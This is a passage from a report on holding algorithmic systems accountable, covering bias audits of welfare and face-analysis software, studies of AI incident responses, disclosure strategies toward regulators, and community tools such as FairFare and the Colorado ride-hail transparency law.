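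A later investigation in Sweden avoided this problem. The social insurance agency refused to disclose its system for detecting fraud in a benefit for parents of sick children, so Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained data from the body that inspects the agency. The data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017, of whom the algorithm had selected 5,082 and the agency had picked 1,047 at random. The reporters used the random group to estimate the characteristics of claimants in general, then compared them with those of the people the algorithm selected. Women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes were over-represented among those the algorithm wrongly flagged. Amnesty International reviewed the analysis before publication and called on the agency to stop using the system.

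The approach is easy to copy and takes patience more than money. An investigator can request the same records from many authorities, since one may agree. If an agency refuses, the investigator can ask its inspectors or auditors instead. Asking whether the agency ever made random checks is also worthwhile, because they provide a control group that few outside investigators could match.

Neither investigation went to court, but an earlier Dutch lawsuit succeeded with much less technical evidence. A group of civil society organisations sued the government over SyRI, a system that combined records from several agencies to flag people for possible fraud. The government refused to disclose how the model worked, so the claimants couldn't prove that it was biased. This secrecy would have hindered a technical audit, but it helped the claimants win. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague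 ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check the system. The government didn't appeal.

### A re-test of face-analysis products

The Rotterdam and Grok cases don't show how much publicity changes a company's product, and the best-known measurement of this is now old. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sent the companies the results before publication. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

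In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Error rate overall, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
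| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and their products improved most for the group with the most errors. The products of the two companies it had not named performed much as the others had a year earlier. This is good evidence that the audit changed the products, because general progress in the field should have helped all five companies.

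The comparison doesn't prove that the first audit caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos have no 2017 results, so either company might have improved from an even worse start. The comparison also covers only five companies, and those named in the first audit may have had more money or better engineers for this kind of work. Still, a gap this large in the demographic group the first audit had highlighted would be a strange coincidence.

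After the first audit, IBM announced that its new version had an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM may have set up its test differently, which is why an independent re-test is more informative than a company's own announcement.

The audit measured accuracy, and a more accurate product can still harm people if the police use it for surveillance. Several companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police in 2020, but they did so during mass US protests over police violence, so the audits were at most one of several causes.

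### What follows a reported incident

Popchanovska and colleagues looked at responses to AI incidents on a much larger scale. They took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the three general incident databases and had a language model list everything anyone did in response. The model found no response in 2,803 articles (29%). It then sorted the responses in 6,893 of the others into 32 types, with up to five labels per entry.

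| Type of response | Share of the 6,893 entries, lowest and highest of the three databases |
|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police, a regulator or a government | 33.5–44.6% |
| An investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| A restriction on the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or another financial or market measure | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance by the party responsible | 3.3–4.4% |

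The labels seem reasonably consistent. On 300 entries, the model agreed with each of two people more closely than those two people agreed with each other. The earlier extraction step was less exact. In a check of 375 statements, another model judged 325 (87%) faithful to the article. Most of the other 50 had dropped a word such as "reportedly" or left out who made the claim, which makes a response look more certain than it was.

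In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, along with 4,743 news reports about them, to see whether the companies responsible had publicly acknowledged what happened. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Only five of these were official statements by a developer or deployer, such as the blog post Microsoft published after its chatbot Tay began to post racist messages in 2016. The rest mostly recorded what victims or lawmakers had done, or comments journalists had obtained from the company. According to Richards and colleagues, even the official statements contained almost nothing about what the company had learned or would do differently.

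The two studies differ widely on how often the same database records a response. Popchanovska and colleagues found some response in 1,136 of its 1,200 entries, or 95%, whereas Richards and colleagues found five official statements. The first figure is high because the taxonomy counts a victim's lawsuit or a police inquiry as a response, even if the company does nothing. It also counts promises and advice. One article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids produced nine responses, including YouTube's statement that it acts quickly when it discovers such material. The second figure is certainly too low, because the database's editors began tagging responses only in 2023.

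Richards and colleagues also found that having an obvious culprit doesn't make a response more likely. The same company had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents whose developer and deployer were both unknown, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a response. In one of them, fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, and the responses came from parents, the school, the police and members of Congress. The comparison is therefore a better measure of public anger than of corporate responsibility. Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies make more effort when they have harmed an organisation rather than individual users, but the main evidence is a contrast between two Microsoft incidents.

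#### Why the visible record flatters companies

Even a perfect count of company responses in these databases would overstate how often companies act, because a harm has to attract attention to get into a database, and attention also makes companies respond. Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 harms in a year, 500 of them reach the press and enter the database, and companies act on 300 of those. The database would show a response rate of 60%. If companies act on only 5% of the other 9,500 harms, the true rate is about 8%.

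Popchanovska and colleagues think denial is probably undercounted, because silence and delay rarely lead to an article. By contrast, a company that fixes something after a scandal will usually announce it.

The database can also understate how often companies fix harms, because companies make many repairs without telling anyone and most entries rest on an early article, which may predate the fix. In June 2026, reporters asked xAI and X about sexualised images of famous women on Grok's website. Neither answered, but the images soon disappeared, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. A count of public statements would have recorded this as no response. Still, in the example above, companies would have to fix 60% of the unseen harms in secret for the database to give the right answer, which is unlikely because they often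 don't know about those harms.

A study could avoid much of this problem by tracking a fixed list of findings from the day somebody reports them, whether or not they reach the news. Researchers would repeat each test after six months and record whether the fault remained.

### Working quietly or naming the company

People who work on these cases disagree about whether to take a finding to a regulator in confidence or to name the company in public.

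The argument for confidentiality is strongest when the regulator can demand documents that outsiders will never see. Ofcom used its powers to collect a large amount of evidence from X. It found that pornography could in some circumstances reach accounts whose owners hadn't proved they were adults, a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok. Ofcom told X, which changed its systems immediately. The public learned of the problem only in October, after the fix, so teenagers couldn't use the announcement to exploit it. X also met targets it had agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspected illegal content faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Confidentiality also protects victims, especially when the evidence consists of intimate images, and makes it easier for a company to admit a fault.

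The drawback is that the outsider loses control of the case. A regulator may decide that it isn't a priority, and under most of the routes in the first table it needn't explain why. Meanwhile, the people at risk don't know about the problem.

Naming a company publicly is most justified when people can use the information to protect themselves, or when the harm is growing quickly. Grok made about 4.6 million images in 11 days, while Ofcom's investigation has so far taken almost 11 months. A confidential report to a regulator would have been much too slow to help the women in those images. Publication also let other groups check AI Forensics' numbers within three weeks. In the face-analysis test, the companies that nobody had named still had high error rates, so an auditor should test and name every major supplier of a product, including those that nobody has complained about.

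Naming a company can also go wrong. A false accusation hurts the company and the investigator's next case, and a criticized company may remove the examples in the story without fixing the underlying fault. This may have happened in June, when images disappeared from Grok's website. In April, after a similar news report, X's safety team had already assured the public that it didn't allow such material.

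An investigator can usually give the regulator the full evidence and publish only the method and the totals. AI Forensics did this when it published percentages and sent the suspected images of children to the authorities. It is harder to decide how long to wait between the two disclosures.

Publication should wait longer in the retail chain's case than the few days that suit the pharmacy's, because job applicants can't protect themselves by avoiding the software. But they lose more jobs with every week of delay. The nonprofit could send its record to the state attorney general, and it should tell the office at the start that it will publish on a set date about a month later. Officials would then have time to order the chain to preserve its records, as the Commission did with X, before a news story gives the chain a reason to delete them.

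## Tools for affected communities

While the state attorney general considers the nonprofit's record, the woman whose complaint began the retail chain case still has no job at the chain. She needs things that a regulator doesn't, starting with confirmation that software is reading her applications and a way to compare her results with other people's. A fine wouldn't by itself make the chain reconsider her applications. She would have more influence acting with a hundred other rejected parents than alone.

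### Questioning a public agency's software

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is for community groups that want to know what software their government uses. The ACLU of Washington (2020), a state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, released it in May 2020 with a group of researchers. It covers systems that help decide bail, insurance claims, and applications for jobs, housing and benefits. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes the toolkit's four parts: a definition of AI, a flowchart for checking whether a technology fits the definition, a worksheet for breaking a system into its components, and a list of questions for officials and suppliers.

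Suppose a tenants' group hears that the city wants to buy software to rank applicants for public housing. Its members could use the flowchart to decide whether the product counts as AI and the worksheet to note its inputs and outputs. At the public hearing, they could ask how often the ranking is wrong and who can overrule it.

The makers tested the toolkit on nine people from civil rights and grassroots groups. According to the eScience Institute's *Findings Usability Research on the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit*, a third of them had only a limited understanding of such systems, and only leaders of civil rights organisations had an advanced understanding. A guide written for the leaders would therefore be too difficult for many of their members. The test was small and measured what people understood, not whether the toolkit helped them get answers from a city council.

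### Sharing legal help and mapping power

People on public benefits often learn about a system only after it has cut their support. The *Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub* is a website for their advocates that the nonprofit Upturn built with Legal Aid of Arkansas and the National Health Law Program. It includes a library of past cases with contact details for the advocates involved, so a lawyer in one state can call someone who has already fought a similar system. Upturn's *Advocates' Guide to Automated Notices* links common faults in official letters to claimants to their likely technical causes and suggests where a fix would do the most good.

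In one of the cases, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement in 2016 with an algorithm that decided how many hours of home care disabled people received. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. People with conditions such as cerebral palsy stood to lose 20% to 50% of their care. Lawyers sued in state and federal courts and won, and they and their clients also campaigned in public. The state stopped using the algorithm. In Missouri, advocates stopped a bad algorithm before it took effect. But the website is for advocates, so a claimant benefits only if a local organisation has time to take the case.

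Campaigners also need to know whom to pressure. The Algorithmic Ecology, which the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and the collective Free Radicals published in 2020, helps them map this. It places the algorithm in the middle, surrounded by the communities it affects, the agencies that operate it, the institutions that support it and the ideas that justify it. The first map was of PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen, and it included academics and funders as well as the Los Angeles police. The police dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the cost during the pandemic, so there is no good evidence that the map caused the decision.

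### Judging an offer in seconds

Drivers for delivery and ride-hail apps have very little time to study an algorithm's decision. GigU's *Driving the Gig Economy's Dignity Revolution* estimates that they have about ten seconds to accept a ride. DoorDash, an American delivery company, also hid part of many large tips. For a job with a $3 fee and a $15 tip, the driver might see an offer of $8 and a note that the total could be higher.

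In 2021 an app called Para revealed the full amount. EntreCourier's *Is Para Dead?*, by a delivery driver, explains how it worked:

1. The driver logged in to DoorDash through Para.
2. DoorDash sent the phone an offer, along with data that its own app would need later, including the full pay.
3. Para read the full pay and displayed it over the offer.

Para grew to nearly 200,000 users. DoorDash then changed its app to send the full amount later in the delivery, and Para's feature stopped working as drivers installed the update. Para switched to predicting tips from its records of past deliveries, but the number of users fell substantially.

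GigU, a Brazilian company formerly called StopClub, makes an app that helps drivers work out what a ride pays. It also complained to Brazil's competition authority that Uber was abusing its economic power. In February 2025 the authority ordered Uber to provide its number of active drivers and details of every driver ban since 2020, including the reasons, although Uber could appeal (WageIndicator's *Uber Ordered to Provide Data on Operations and Driver Bans Since 2020* (2025)). No driver could have compiled this information alone, but the order requires Uber to give it to the authority rather than to drivers. GigU also has commercial interests that may differ from the drivers'.

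### FairFare and a Colorado law

A bill to make ride-hail companies in Colorado more transparent failed in 2023. Some organisers at the drivers' union thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe how they helped the union, Colorado Independent Drivers United, collect its own data.

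Drivers first suspected that the apps' bonus offers were misleading. To study this, they would have had to take screenshots within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. An organiser suggested measuring the "take rate" instead, the share of a passenger's fare that the platform keeps. The researchers proposed putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Drivers rejected this because a passenger's complaint could get them "deactivated", or removed from the app.

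The FairFare team used Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves gig workers' pay records with their permission. To check its accuracy, one researcher drove for Uber and another took several rides with them. Drivers who joined FairFare linked their Uber accounts, which supplied their whole trip histories, and answered three questions about how much Uber took, what would be fair and what affected the rate. They then saw their average, highest and lowest take rates. The study left out Lyft because Argyle's data didn't show what Lyft's riders paid.

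FairFare calculates the rate for each ride:

take rate = platform fees / (rider's price − tip) × 100

If a rider pays $25 including a $3 tip, and Uber's fees are $6.60, the take rate is 6.60/22, or 30%.

Forty-five drivers supplied 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. On average, the rider paid $24.71, the driver received $13.60 plus a $2.82 tip, and Uber's fees were $7.44. Uber's average take rate was 30%. (The formula gives 34% for these average amounts, presumably because the published figure averages the rates of individual rides, weighting cheap and expensive rides equally.) Drivers had guessed 55% and thought 21% would be fair. The actual rate peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and fell to about 24% in 2024.

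Calacci and colleagues also found that Uber kept a larger share of fares during "surge" periods, when high demand pushes up prices. The most common take rate was 39% on surge rides and 27% on others. But the average on surge rides was 31%, only a point above the average for all rides, so the finding depends heavily on whether the most common rate or the average is used. The researchers also excluded rides with a negative take rate, such as those on which Uber lost money because of a discount, which raises the overall figure. The union recruited the drivers, who may not be typical. Uber also has to pay insurance and other costs from its share.

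Other published figures are higher. More Perfect Union, a media organisation that supports the drivers, publicised preliminary FairFare results in which the most common take rates were about 46% on ordinary rides and 53% on surge rides. *Unpacking Uber and Lyft's Predatory Take Rates*, by the advocacy group NELP, puts the average for both companies at around 40% and notes that only the companies have pay data for all their drivers.

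#### How organisers used the results

The extremes were more useful to the campaign than the average. Organisers thought that rides on which Uber kept 80% or more best supported what drivers had been telling legislators. *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz, 2025) reports that Uber kept as little as 10% on other rides, and such variation makes it hard for drivers to plan their work.

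Colorado's governor signed a transparency bill for ride-hailing companies in June 2024. Since February 2025, companies have had to show drivers what the rider paid as soon as a ride ends, and show riders what the driver will receive before they decide on a tip. Uber cooperated in drafting the law, then challenged it in court on free-speech grounds and lost, according to Princeton CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare*. Companies must also have a written policy on deactivations that includes a procedure for reconsidering them (Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *INFO #23*, 2024). The state can fine companies that break the law, and people harmed by a violation can sue. From August 2026, companies must report on rides and deactivations twice a year (Plural Policy's *SB24 075*, 2024). The law sets no minimum pay and no maximum take rate.

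It is hard to say how much FairFare contributed. Two organisers said in an interview that the data had helped them decide what to argue for and prepare for negotiations. But the organisers hoped to keep working with the researchers, one of whom worked part-time for the union, and Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected the answers. The researchers also can't trace any phrase in the law to their data. In their 2025 summary, they credited FairFare with helping to influence the bill's language and passage. In the summary of the journal version, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026) report only an influence on "state-level advocacy", which fits the evidence better.

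Drivers in Seattle can now also use FairFare to support claims for compensation after a wrongful deactivation. They must show what they earned each day in the 12 weeks before the deactivation, and FairFare can print this record. By December 2025, the tool held data on four million rides from more than 1,000 accounts.

British drivers have a legal right to request their own data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) describes a two-year audit of Uber that used such requests to answer workers' questions, and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange now uses the results as evidence. But this method also depends on companies complying with requests, and Calacci and colleagues report that platforms hampered the group's efforts by not doing so.

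Pay is only one part of the job, and *Gig2Gether* (2025) criticises an earlier tool, the Shipt Calculator, for relying on wage data alone. The original complaint about bonuses in Colorado remains unstudied because neither the drivers nor Argyle had suitable records.

### Participation washing

A benefits agency is participation washing if it holds a meeting about software it has already bought and then cites the attendance as public support. The people who came had no say in the purchase and received no pay for their time.

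The most obvious remedy is to pay people for taking part. Auditors who spoke to Ojewale and colleagues called for fair compensation, and a driver who spends an hour in a workshop loses an hour's fares. Extra income can reduce some benefits, so organisers should check the rules before paying people who receive them.

People also need a say in the research question, early enough to change it. The Colorado drivers had this, and by objecting to the scannable codes they protected themselves from a risk the researchers hadn't seen. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that participation should continue after the first audit, with repeated observation leading to changes in the system.

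Giving communities control of the data is harder. Drivers can have FairFare delete their records at any time, but only the research team has access to the full dataset. This protects drivers' privacy but leaves the union dependent on the team for analysis. The organisers have said they would like to do their own research, such as comparing states with and without pay laws. A community group could get more control by appointing members to a committee that approves each new use of the data.

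Finally, participants need results they can use. The researchers gave the union a slide deck with charts and a short explanation of each finding, which an organiser could take straight to a legislator.

Giving participants more control can make an audit less independent. When the average take rate was lower than drivers expected, the organisers looked for ways to produce data that matched their members' accounts. A campaign can reasonably choose which true facts to emphasise, but an auditor who does this will lose credibility once the company publishes the rest. The two sides could agree beforehand that members choose the question and researchers publish the full answer, whatever it is.

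### Funding, upkeep and retaliation

Most of these tools still exist in 2026, but an online page is weak evidence that anybody uses or maintains them. The eScience Institute's *Algorithmic Equity Toolkit* page and Upturn's page for the benefits hub were both online in July. The Algorithmic Ecology is a method that works with pen and paper, so nobody has to keep it running. Apple's store still listed Para in May, and The Rideshare Guy's *Para App Review 2026* says it can automatically decline offers that don't meet a driver's criteria. However, AppGoblin's *Para* page lists the app's last update as May 2024 and estimates about 24 new installs a month.

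Short-term funding paid for much of the early work. The equity toolkit was developed in a university summer programme, and a 2023 grant from the Mozilla Technology Fund covered part of FairFare. Such funding can produce a first version, but these tools need repairs for as long as people use them. A single DoorDash update disabled Para's main feature. FairFare would lose its data if Argyle closed, raised its prices or could no longer read Uber accounts, so the researchers plan to build their own collection method. The Colorado disclosures are more durable than either app's access to data, because Uber can't lawfully end them with an update.

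Workers who share data also risk their income. Union organisers told Calacci and colleagues that drivers had lost their accounts for asking passengers about fares. Losing an account is usually permanent, at least in Chicago. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports that fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers removed from ride-hail apps there were reinstated. That figure covers removals for any reason, so it doesn't show how common retaliation is, but the low chance of reinstatement explains why drivers are cautious. The organisers in Colorado had trouble getting people to sign up, even after asking repeatedly.

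FairFare stores names separately from trip records, and Argyle has no contract requiring it to tell Uber who takes part. Even so, the time and place of a few rides could identify a driver, and a court could order the researchers to hand over the names. A tool can reduce this risk by collecting less detail, such as the hour and district of a ride instead of the minute and street.

A union can also protect drivers by raising a pattern of unfair deactivations with a company without naming those who reported it. In September 2026, California's labour relations board recognised the Gig Workers Union as the representative of Uber and Lyft drivers (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*).
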